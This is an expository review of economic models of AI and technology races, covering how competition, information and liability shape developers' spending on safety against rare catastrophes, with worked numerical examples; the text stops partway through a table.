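# Does Competition Make Technology Developers Neglect Rare Catastrophes?

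## What is claimed, and the ideas needed to test it

Companies and governments that develop a powerful technology must decide how much time and money to spend on preventing accidents. Competition may change that decision, because a developer that stops to test its product can lose customers or military advantage to one that does not. Economists, and more recently AI researchers, have asked whether this pressure leads developers to neglect disasters that are unlikely but very large.

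In a simple example, five equal firms face a disaster that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would cost each firm $10 billion, whichever of them caused it. One firm can release its next product earlier by cutting its testing short, which raises the yearly chance of disaster to 1.2 percent. This adds $100 million a year to the five firms' combined expected loss (0.2 percent of $50 billion), but only $20 million of that falls on the firm that hurried. If the early release earns that firm an extra $40 million, hurrying is profitable for it, although the group as a whole is worse off. The other four firms have the same incentive. Once all five hurry, the chance of disaster is 2 percent, each firm's expected loss has risen by $100 million a year, and much of the $40 million has disappeared because no firm is earlier than the others.

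*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the same fraction in a model of AI companies. If there are N companies, each one considers only 1/N of the danger that its own speed adds.

People inside the AI industry describe their position in similar terms. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). They wrote that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research (letter reprinted in full in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The letter is good evidence of what the signatories believe about their incentives, but other evidence is needed to establish whether competition has this effect and how large it is.

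### Three separate claims

The first claim is that competition makes correlated failures, in which several competitors fail at once, more frequent or more severe. The second is that competitors systematically underweight rare risks, meaning that they give those risks less influence on their decisions than the risks' probability and size warrant. The third is that models and simulations of competing systems support the first two.

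The claim that firms neglect rare risks and the claim that they fail together can be true or false independently. Firms might neglect rare risks but fail one at a time, for different reasons, or they might weigh every risk correctly and still fail together because they all bought the same faulty part. A model can generate either pattern under suitable assumptions.

Testing the claims about outcomes and decisions also requires comparing what developers did with what they would have done with fewer rivals, with less to gain from being first, or under a common rule. A disaster in a competitive industry, or carelessness at a competing firm, isn't enough to show that competition was the cause, because monopolies and government departments have been careless too.

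Competition also doesn't have to push developers towards danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats competition as a source of risk, but accepts that liability, coordination and the commercial benefits of reliable systems can alter the outcome. One of the experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that developers will want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", after the 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania, because of the backlash from the public and regulators. Formal models differ even on whether an additional rival makes developers more or less careful.

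### Hazard rates, externalities and equilibrium

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards accumulate. Gan gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month, which over a year comes to a probability of about 11 percent. (It is slightly under 12 because a disaster can only strike in, say, June if the months before June went by without one.)

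Working faster can raise a developer's hazard rate, but it also shortens the time the developer is exposed to it. A hurried project with a hazard of 2 percent a month that finishes in six months carries a total risk of about 11 percent. A careful project with half that hazard that takes eighteen months carries about 16 percent. Evidence that competitors run a higher hazard per month is therefore not enough to show that they run a higher risk overall.

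An externality is the part of a harm that falls on others and that the actor therefore leaves out of its decision. In the five-firm example, it is the $80 million of added expected loss that falls on the four rivals. A little unusually, the firm that causes the disaster also suffers from it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this shared catastrophe with the conventional case, in which an outside party bears all the harm, as when a factory pollutes a river that its owners never use. Sharing the catastrophe gives each firm some reason for care, but in the example the firm's own added expected loss is only $20 million, against a reward of $40 million.

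The example also illustrates an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by departing alone. Suppose all five firms are hurrying and one considers returning to full testing. This would cut the yearly chance of disaster from 2.0 to 1.8 percent and save the firm $20 million in expected losses, but it would also put the firm behind the other four. If falling behind costs $40 million, the same amount that getting ahead earned, the firm keeps hurrying. All five would prefer that everyone test fully, but no firm can bring that about alone.

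Competitive pressure holds them there. It is how much a competitor's chance of winning rises if it shifts a little effort from safety to speed while its rivals' choices stay fixed. This is different from the number of competitors. Two developers who are almost level may face a great deal of pressure, while a developer with ten rivals may face almost none if they are all too far behind to catch up.

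### Failing together, failing less often

Competitors' failures are correlated when they happen together more often than they would if they were independent. If two firms each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and nothing connects them, both will fail in the same year about once in 10,000 years. If both fail in the same year about once in 1,000 years, something connects them, even though each firm still has a 1 percent chance of failing. The link might be a common supplier, a method that one copied from the other, or a shock that hits both.

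Correlation and average risk can move in opposite directions. For example, ten firms that each fail independently with a 1 percent chance a year have a higher average risk, but less correlated failures, than ten firms that always fail together with a 0.5 percent chance a year.

| | Ten independent firms, 1% each | Ten firms that fail together, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per year | 0.10 | 0.05 |
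| Chance of at least one failure in a year | 9.6% | 0.5% |
| Chance that all ten fail in the same year | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1 in 200 |

The firms that fail together are twice as safe as the independent ones when judged by individual or average failure rates, but far more dangerous for a society that needs at least one of the ten to keep working. Which arrangement is worse depends on how losses add up. If every failure costs $1 billion regardless of what happens to the other firms, the expected loss is $100 million a year with independent firms and $50 million with linked ones. If losing all ten at once costs $100 billion, because nobody is left to take over their customers, the expected loss with linked firms is $500 million a year.

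Competition could make firms' failures more alike or less alike. Firms in a hurry may copy whatever already works and buy the same components, which gives them similar weaknesses, while firms that compete by being different may end up with different ones.

### Four reasons why a firm might neglect a rare disaster

If an investigator finds that a firm skipped an important safety test, at least four explanations are possible, and they call for different remedies.

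**The firm misjudged the probability.** Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes two forms of this error in the research on insurance. Myopic people underestimate how common a loss is on average, while optimistic people get the average right but believe their own chance is lower. A firm that makes either mistake would skip the test even if it had no rivals and bore the whole $50 billion itself, and better information should change its conduct. Competition need not cause the error, though it may contribute if it leaves less time for checking or attracts unusually confident founders. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that overconfidence can persist among competing firms much more easily when disasters are rare than when they are frequent.

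**The firm judged the probability correctly but bears only part of the loss.** This is the firm in the five-firm example. Telling it the true probability would not change its decision, because it already knows the probability. Merging the five firms into one, or making each pay for all the danger it adds, would change its decision. The problem is likely to be worst where victims cannot easily identify who harmed them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that private actors have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. The problem is likely to be mildest where the victims are customers who can see how safe a product is and will pay for safety.

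Something similar can happen inside a single firm. Trout quotes John Downer's book *Rational Accidents* (2024) on managers, who typically hold a post for a few years and answer to quarterly earnings. If the hazard is 1 percent a year, a manager who stays for four years has a 96 percent chance of leaving before a catastrophe occurs.

Misjudgment and incentives are easy to confuse from outside, since both can lead a developer to skip a test. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) distinguishes them, concluding that safety failures may arise because competition changes the strategic value of taking a risk, as well as because developers underestimate it.

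**The firm could not pay for the whole loss.** Limited liability here means that an injurer can lose no more than it owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets, who will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. He applies the same logic to an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant which could cause billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on safety. In Shavell's model of strict liability, where an injurer is liable for any accident it causes, injurers with more assets take more care, and those with very few assets take none.

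The rest of the loss falls on the victims, so this too is an externality. But the evidence for it would look different, because it appears only when the potential loss exceeds what the firm owns, gets worse as the disaster gets larger, and would affect a poor monopolist as much as a poor competitor. It may also matter less for the richest developers. Using 2025 figures, Trout thought that a sudden liability of $20 billion would probably bankrupt most of the smaller AI startups but was extremely unlikely to bankrupt Alphabet or Microsoft. That is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, and a catastrophe could cost far more.

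The risk of bankruptcy can also make firms more careful, because their owners would lose future profits as well as present assets. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm's level of care depends on what is most likely to bankrupt it. The firm may take more care than one with no financial constraints if the main threat is an accident, but it takes too little if the main threat is poor profits. Competition could therefore make a firm less careful if rivals reduce its profit margins enough that poor profits become a greater threat than accidents.

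Selection is the spread of whatever traits or policies have lately done best, whether or not anyone chose them. A firm can survive, for example, because it happened to ignore a risk. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that markets select firms by the profits they make, not by the reasoning behind their decisions. The more uncertain the world, he thought, the more likely profits are to go to the "venturesome and lucky" instead of to careful people who gather facts.

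This process can easily favor firms that neglect rare disasters. Suppose a hundred firms spend nothing on precautions, and each therefore runs a 1 percent chance a year of a ruinous accident. After ten years about ninety are still in business, each with a decade of saved safety costs to invest in growth. Their managers need not have misjudged the risk, and may never have thought about it. If accidents ruin only careless firms, the careful ones might win out over a long enough period. But a catastrophe that ruins every firm never gives the careful ones an advantage over their rivals. Detecting selection requires following many firms over time to see which kinds grow, since interviews with the managers of any one firm will not reveal it.

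### Why rarity makes all of this hard to test

Rare catastrophes provide very few events to count. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a year in an industry with little competition, and competition doubles it to 2 percent, which would be a large effect. The chance of fifty years without a disaster is 61 percent in the first industry and 36 percent in the competitive one, so an observer who sees fifty such years has only weak evidence about which industry it is. Ruling out a hazard of 1 percent or more at the usual 5 percent significance level takes about 300 years without a disaster.

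Observing thirty firms for ten years also gives 300 firm-years, but pooling firms this way works only if they fail independently. If all thirty would fail together, ten years of data on them contain roughly as much information as ten years of data on one. So the claim about correlated failures concerns the case where the data are least informative.

Near-misses are more common than disasters, so investigators often study them instead, but they are hard to interpret. A near-miss may indicate that the safeguards worked, or that they failed and luck prevented the accident. A rise in the number of reports can mean that danger is growing, or only that staff have become more willing to report.

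A long record of survival is weak evidence for a similar reason. Alchian uses an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. A million pairs of people toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the loser of the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing, purely by chance. Alchian argues that a firm's survival for a hundred years likewise proves nothing about its foresight unless we know how many firms started and what risks they took. The same caution applies to a technology that several rivals have developed for decades without catastrophe.

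Finally, the effect of competition is hard to isolate. Nobody can rerun the development of nuclear weapons or AI with one developer instead of several, and industries that differ in how competitive they are usually differ in other ways too. Models and laboratory experiments avoid this problem by varying competition while holding everything else fixed, but the disaster is then just an assumption in an equation or a volunteer's loss of a few dollars.

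## Models in which developers choose their safety level once

In the simplest models of a technology race, each developer chooses once how careful to be, all the choices take effect together, and one developer wins. No developer can pause halfway or learn from a rival's accident. These models leave out much of what happens in a real race, but economists can use them to calculate how the danger changes when they add a rival or let rivals see each other's progress.

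### A lead gives room for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) sets out the model on which much of the later work builds. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Each team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that skips a fifth of its precautions (s = 0.8) therefore raises its score by 0.2, but if it wins, its AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster.

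A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team receives 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. With e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and with e = 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team is 0.2 ahead of the next, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could win by choosing slightly less than 0.4. It would do so, because that would be worth about 0.4 to it, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.3 (a 60 percent chance of getting 0.5). The leader is secure only if it lowers its safety level to 0.4. To beat that, the second team would have to go below 0.2, which is worth no more to it than letting the leader win.

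In general, if the leader has safety s and a lead of Δ, and enmity is e, undercutting is worth s − Δ to the second team and holding back is worth s(1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level of safety, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, the risk of disaster is 60 percent at enmity 0.5 and 20 percent at enmity 0.25.

This leaves both teams worse off than if both could have promised complete safety. At enmity 0.5, their expected payoffs are 0.4 and 0.2 instead of 1 and 0.5. Each team knows the exact probability of disaster, so if they underweight the risk, it is because of their incentives.

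Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that a team's only reason to skip precautions is to improve its chance of winning the race. A lone team would therefore choose complete safety, so all of the danger in the model comes from competition. Real monopolists can save money by skipping precautions, so some danger could remain without competition.

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and calculate the average risk of disaster. If µ is large, capability usually decides the race, because skipping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score. At enmity 0.5, their formulas give the following risks.

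| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Raising the enmity never lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, partly because the leader then tends to have a closer rival. With µ = 1 and full information, the average capability gap between the top two teams is 1/3 when there are two teams and 1/6 when there are five. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill counts for a lot, because only weak teams then take risks, and the strongest of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

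### Whether more rivals raise the risk

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, concludes that competition between two rivals is more dangerous than competition among three or more. The paper opens with the wartime fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and its model describes a similar risk. Each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but loosening them past an unknown threshold causes a catastrophe that harms every player.

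Only the most reckless player's choice affects the risk, because one player crossing the threshold is enough to cause a catastrophe. A player that is stricter than its most reckless rival therefore weakens itself without making anybody safer, so it does better to loosen its restrictions. In equilibrium all players choose the same level, even if some care much more about winning than others. The player who values winning most determines what that level can be, so replacing one of the other players with a cautious company would change nothing.

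The value that the player keenest to win places on winning is π, on a scale where a catastrophe is worth −1 and losing safely is worth 0. A player with π = 0.1 would accept a risk of catastrophe of up to about 9 percent in return for certain victory. Polborn uses α to measure how strongly a small advantage affects who wins. With α = 10 and two evenly matched players, a player who loosens restrictions by 1 percent raises their chance of winning from 50 to about 52.5 percent. With five players, the same change raises it from 20 to about 21.6 percent. This increase measures competitive pressure, and for N players it is α(N − 1)/N² percentage points.

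A level of restriction short of complete recklessness can be an equilibrium only if the keenest player has nothing to gain by loosening slightly further:

[(N − 1)/N²] · [π/(1 + π/N)] · α ≤ survival elasticity

The survival elasticity is the percentage by which the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls when restrictions loosen by 1 percent. If that loosening lowers the chance from 60 percent to 58.8 percent, a fall of 2 percent, the elasticity is 2. The left side is the extra chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the prize and divided by what the player would lose in a catastrophe. The player would lose its survival, worth 1, and its expected share of the prize, π/N.

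With π = 0.1 and α = 10, the left side is about 0.24 for two players and 0.16 for five, so the five players stop loosening sooner. In Polborn's numerical example, where risk rises in proportion to looseness, the chance of catastrophe is then 19 percent with two players and 14 percent with five. Two players produce the highest risk as long as π is no more than 1, meaning that even the keenest player would not accept more than a 50 percent chance of catastrophe in order to win.

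Additional players reduce the gain from recklessness because there are more rivals to beat. They hardly reduce the harm to the reckless player, because "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die." This is compatible with Gan's 1/N fraction because, as N grows, a company ignores more of the total harm, but the harm to itself, which it does consider, stays the same size.

Polborn's model also applies to small probabilities. If π is 0.001, the most eager player would accept at most a 0.1 percent risk, even in exchange for certain victory. But with two players and α = 10, the same example gives a risk of 0.25 percent. Neither player can reduce that risk by becoming stricter, because the other's choice would still determine it.

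Technical progress on safety may not help either. In the example, unless the players have already removed every restriction, halving the danger at every level of restriction leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged, because they respond by loosening their restrictions.

These figures describe the least dangerous equilibrium. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too, and if α is high enough, it is the only one. Polborn does not estimate α for any real industry, so his results are better evidence of whether the risk rises or falls than of how large it is.

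Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. They model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The firms share a fixed pool of resources, and each divides its share between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe. When the pool is split among more firms, they spend more of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

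Polborn worked on both papers, but they make different assumptions about what happens when a competitor is added. In his 2025 model, a new player arrives at full strength and takes nothing from the others, whereas in the 2026 model the same resources are divided among more firms.

In a simplified calculation, new firms reduce competitive pressure if they bring their own resources and increase it if they divide the existing ones. Suppose that a firm's chance of being first equals its share of the industry's total spending on speed, and that two firms spend 50 units each. If one of them moves one unit from safety to speed, its chance rises by 0.50 percentage points. If three more firms join and also spend 50 each, the same move raises its chance by 0.32 points. But if five firms split the original 100 units equally, the move raises it by 0.79 points, because one unit is a larger fraction of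 each firm's spending.

Splitting the pool among more firms also reduces the resources the winner devotes to safety, even if every firm always devotes half of its resources to it. If 200 units were split equally, the winner would devote 50 units to safety with two firms, but only 20 with five.

So the answer may depend on how the additional competitors arise. If a court breaks up a large AI company, it divides an existing stock of chips and engineers, which resembles the 2026 model. If a government builds a new laboratory with new chips, the situation is closer to the 2025 model, unless the laboratory hires its engineers from existing companies.

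Armstrong and colleagues don't divide any resources when they add teams, but they usually find that the risk rises, because in their model a team's skipped precautions matter only if that team wins. When teams know nothing about capabilities, each of five teams has a 20 percent chance of winning, and so only a 20 percent chance that its own carelessness will matter. As more teams join, the expected harm from skipping a precaution falls, while the advantage stays the same. In Polborn's 2025 model, by contrast, every player uses its technology, so a reckless player may cause the catastrophe whether or not it wins the prize.

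### Racing for a prize with negative value

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms continue to race.

Suppose that AGI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 50, and that otherwise the firm that builds it gains 10. Building it is then worth −2 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50). If a rival builds it instead, the firm still has a 20 percent chance of losing 50 but gains nothing otherwise, which is worth −10 on average. All the firms would prefer that nobody built AGI, but each would rather build it than have a rival build it. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

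The example assumes that the catastrophe is equally likely whoever builds AGI. A firm that believes its rivals are more careless has even more reason to race.

The same critical number of firms determines whether giving each firm more resources makes AGI safer. More resources always bring AGI sooner. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, more resources also lower the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe, because firms put some of the extra into safety, but when there are more firms, that chance rises. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the danger in an industry with few firms and reduce it in one with many. Dziuda suggested both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

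In this model, a firm that credibly commits to slower, safer development causes its rivals to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Bueno de Mesquita argued that this helps explain why AI companies might want regulation, because a rule that binds every firm reduces the pressure to give up safety to keep pace.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues considered their most surprising result to be that more information can increase the risk, as the table above shows. In every column, teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. Once they know their own, learning their rivals' capabilities lowers the risk if skill counts for little but raises it if skill counts for a lot.

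In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) tested how far this depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. They studied two states racing to build a dangerous military technology and gave the weaker one some chance of winning by luck. A parameter m measures how decisive a lead is. A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins about 60 percent of the time when m is 2, 77 percent when m is 6 and 98 percent when m is 20. As m becomes very large, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

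States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are almost level and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the danger from near-ties dominates only when small leads decide the race. When luck matters more, even a state that is exactly level with its rival gains little by cutting safety. In their simulation with enmity at 0.9, a race in which both capabilities are public is safer than one in which each state knows only its own if m, which measures how much a lead affects who wins, is below about 6.

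A race may also become more decisive as it goes on. In the early years of nuclear research, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the US and British governments were much more confident about what they had to do. If AI follows a similar path, publishing capabilities might reduce the danger early on and increase it near the end.

A weaker form of the result that ignorance is safest still holds. States that don't even know their own capability never run a higher risk than states that know only their own. This is hard to apply in practice. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to such ignorance, because nobody knew how difficult AI was or which approach would work. That description is less plausible for companies that release competing products every few months.

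Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of secrecy with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that Soviet factories were turning them out like sausages. The United States built up its arsenal quickly, and when it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case fits the model but is a weak test of it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose it as an illustration, and because the build-up shows that the United States hurried but not how much more likely an accident became.

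They also consider races in which the loser's carelessness contributes to the disaster, for example because both states test their weapons. This makes the race more dangerous. Suppose neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 0.9, and both would skip some precautions even if only the winner's safety level counted. If the loser's safety level counts equally, each state chooses only 55 percent of the safety level it would otherwise choose, because part of the benefit of its precautions now goes to its rival, whose success it barely values.

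### Helping the developer that is behind

If near-ties are dangerous, policies that bring competitors closer together may be too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines this with a model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A government or a supplier can make computing power cheaper for all developers or for only one.

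The results depend on how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves, which Jensen and colleagues call θ. A θ of zero means it becomes no harder. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them. If a developer doubles the computing power for both, the odds that it avoids causing a disaster improve by about 19 percent when θ is 0.5 but worsen by about 29 percent when θ is 2. For identical developers, cheaper computing power therefore makes disaster less likely if θ is below 1 and more likely if it is above 1. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, by contrast, the effect of extra resources depends on the number of firms.

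A subsidy for the less productive of two developers can backfire when θ is high, because it narrows the gap between them and they respond by cutting safety. The same subsidy does less harm, or even helps, if it goes to the more productive developer, whose larger lead then lets it be careful. When θ is very high, no subsidy is best. When θ is low, subsidizing the less productive developer can be the better policy, because a developer that would otherwise have been far behind has less reason to cut safety.

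In this model, a huge subsidy for one developer always makes the race safer, because its rivals become practically unable to compete and it can spend its cheap computing power on safety. Jensen and colleagues warn that this result depends on the winner's prize being fixed. A company that earns more from a better system, even without rivals, would not devote all of its advantage to safety.

Developers can also disagree about how easy safety is to achieve, and subsidizing the more realistic one can either reduce or increase the danger. It reduces the danger if the other developer wrongly thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. If their beliefs differ only a little, the subsidy often increases the danger.

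Jensen and colleagues got these results by solving the model by computer at many combinations of parameters and accepting a claim if it held at all of them. They did not prove the claims mathematically, so exceptions could exist between the combinations they tried. They describe the claims as robust observations about the model, which seems right.

### Releasing now or waiting for a rival to try

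A developer can also choose when to release a product that may be unsafe. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026, Toulouse School of Economics) models two firms that can either release immediately or spend a period testing first. If a firm releases alone and its product proves safe, it keeps more than half the market after its rival enters. If the product is unsafe, the firm pays damages and withdraws.

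In the model's simplest case, testing reveals every danger. Suppose each product has a 1 percent chance of being unsafe, independently of the other, and a monopolist with a safe product earns 1 per period. The first firm to release keeps 60 percent of the market. If an unsafe product costs its maker 105 in damages, releasing before testing loses 0.06 on average (0.99 − 1.05), so two firms that coordinated would wait. But releasing first brings a lasting advantage worth about 0.10, so each firm does better by releasing immediately, whatever its rival does.

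With damages of 115, each firm does what it expects the other to do, so both waiting and both hurrying are equilibria. Choi and colleagues call the second outcome a race driven by "fear of missing out." With damages of 130, both wait. The first-mover advantage therefore limits how large a loss the firms will accept to be early.

Choi and colleagues find that a race becomes more likely as the two products' risks become more correlated. If both products are safe or unsafe together, a safe firm is more likely to face a safe rival later, so it has more to gain from arriving first. With perfect testing, though, this effect is tiny when danger is rare. If each product has a 1 percent chance of being unsafe, moving from independent to perfectly correlated risks increases the value of being first by about 1 percent. At a 50 percent chance, the same change doubles that value. The model assumes the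 correlation, which represents AI companies building on similar foundations, and does not address whether competition led them to do so.

Competition can also delay releases. If tests are unreliable and the two products' risks are closely correlated, a firm can learn whether its product is safe by letting its rival release first. Both firms may then wait, even though their joint profits would be higher if they released early. But when the potential harm to the public is large, Choi and colleagues find that it is usually best for society if neither firm releases early.

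The limit on liability that Shavell described can lead a firm to release early even without a rival. In the example above, a firm that could pay at most 50 in damages would expect to gain 0.49 by releasing before testing (0.99 − 0.50).

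## Models in which developers can slow down and speed up

When developers can change speed during a race, instead of choosing once, the threat of a large enough shared catastrophe might lead all of them to hold back. Each has a reason to stop and can check whether the others have stopped. Economists who have modeled this disagree about whether it would happen.

### A loss that drops out of the decision

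In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in 2025 and which he revised in 2026, David Tan argues that no shared catastrophe is large enough to deter developers once a race is under way. In his model, two rivals are both able to deploy AGI, and the race ends when one of them does. The first to deploy pays a cost, I. With probability q its system works safely and brings it V. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each rival D. If the winner takes everything, the two roles have these expected values:

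Leading: qV − (1 − q)D − I

Following: −(1 − q)D

The difference between the two lines is qV − I, because the expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both and cancels. A developer that expects its rival to deploy therefore does better by going first whenever qV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose deploying a system costs $10 billion and carries a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost each rival $1 trillion. If the system is safe, it is worth $15 billion to the developer that deploys first. The expected value of going first is then about −$5 billion, and the expected value of letting a rival go first is −$10 billion. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, these values would be about −$95 billion and −$100 billion. In both cases a developer does almost $5 billion better by going first than by following, although both would be better off if nobody deployed.

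Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, a developer prefers leading to following once a safe system is worth about $10 billion, but deployment covers the developer's own expected losses only if the system is worth at least $20 billion. With the larger catastrophe, the $10 billion threshold stays the same, but the $20 billion threshold rises to $111 billion. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which rivals deploy at an expected loss. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found a similar trap in their one-shot model, where firms race for a prize with negative value.

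The cancellation depends on what happens to a developer that waits. Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that holds back, and can retaliate if attacked, expects to survive. Its payoff from waiting is therefore about zero, so D stays in the comparison and a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. In the AGI model, if a developer waits, its rival deploys on the same date with the same chance of disaster, so D cancels. The model allows safety to improve with time, but it compares leading and following on a single date, so it leaves out the benefit of both developers delaying.

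One of Tan's two proposed remedies is a liability that falls only on the developer that deploys. If that developer had to pay 2D after a catastrophe, it would wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two rivals combined, which in the example means a value of about $30 billion. Tan acknowledges that nobody could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller liabilities would still help.

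In his practical version, unlike in his formula, developers would deposit money in advance and lose it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. Because that penalty is certain, it could be much smaller. In the example, losing $20 billion for certain has the same effect as a 1 percent chance of owing $2 trillion.

The other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower receives a fraction S of the value of a safe system, the advantage of leading shrinks to (1 − 2S)qV − I. In the example, giving the follower a third of the prize delays deployment until it is worthwhile for the two developers together. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the follower would have to receive 48 percent for the same result.

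Tan also doubts that smaller disasters would slow the race by serving as warnings. A warning might persuade developers that D is larger than they thought, but D does not affect who wants to go first. The warning could even speed developers up if each considers itself the safer one. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a developer that puts its own risk at 1 percent and its rival's at 2 percent sees a $10 billion benefit in preventing its rival from deploying. That covers the whole cost of deployment, and both developers may reason this way at once.

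This conclusion is too strong if the accident also makes developers doubt that their systems will work. In Tan's formula, lowering q from 99 to 50 percent doubles the value at which going first becomes attractive, from about $10 billion to $20 billion. Tan also accepts that a severe enough accident could lead governments to impose liability or prize-sharing.

### A leader that makes itself safer by pausing

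*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about catastrophes that are sufficiently likely. The paper responds to the September 2026 calls by AI company heads to slow development. It models two firms that can change their speed at any time, from a complete pause to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g < 1.

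Neither firm is in danger while the more advanced firm, the leader, stays at or below the threshold. Once the leader passes it, both firms face a hazard that depends on how far beyond it the leader has gone, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the leader then pauses, the danger lasts only until safety catches up. Pausing therefore protects the leader as well as its rival.

Each firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. Since α is larger than β, profits grow at α − β a year when both firms race. Suppose that the firms are level at the threshold and discount future profits at a rate r. If they pace together, advancing only as fast as safety does, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no hazard. If they race together, their profits grow faster but they face a hazard, which for simplicity is a constant h. Per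 dollar of current yearly profit, each firm is then worth:

Pacing: 1 / [r − g(α − β)]

Racing: 1 / [r − (α − β) + h]

Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger, and r then cancels from the comparison:

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. In the full model, the hazard can rise as the firms get further ahead of the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh replace h with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

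If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.04, profits grow by 4 percent a year when the firms race and 2 percent when they pace. Pacing is better for the firms only if the effective hazard is at least 2 percent a year. If the hazard is 1 percent a year, they earn more on average by racing, although the chance of a disaster within fifty years is then 39 percent.

Below this line, the firms cannot keep pacing together, because either could race and do at least as well as if both raced. The less likely disasters therefore go unguarded. A single owner choosing one pace for both firms would also race, so rivalry is not the cause. Racing here would count as neglecting the risk only because of losses outside the two firms. Fudenberg and Koh leave these losses out, but note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took them into account.

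Rivalry matters when the hazard is above the line. A leader whose rival will race regardless gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth by slowing to the pace of safety, because the rival's progress hurts it equally either way. The leader gains from slowing only if the hazard exceeds this loss. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, this second line is 5 percent a year. Between 2 and 5 percent, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so the firms can be stuck racing even though both would prefer to pace. Above 5 percent, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that was ahead would gain by slowing down for a while.

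With these numbers and a 12 percent discount rate, the model gives the following results. The last column shows how long firms could hide their progress from each other before pacing broke down.

| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Equilibrium strategies | Longest delay that still allows pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
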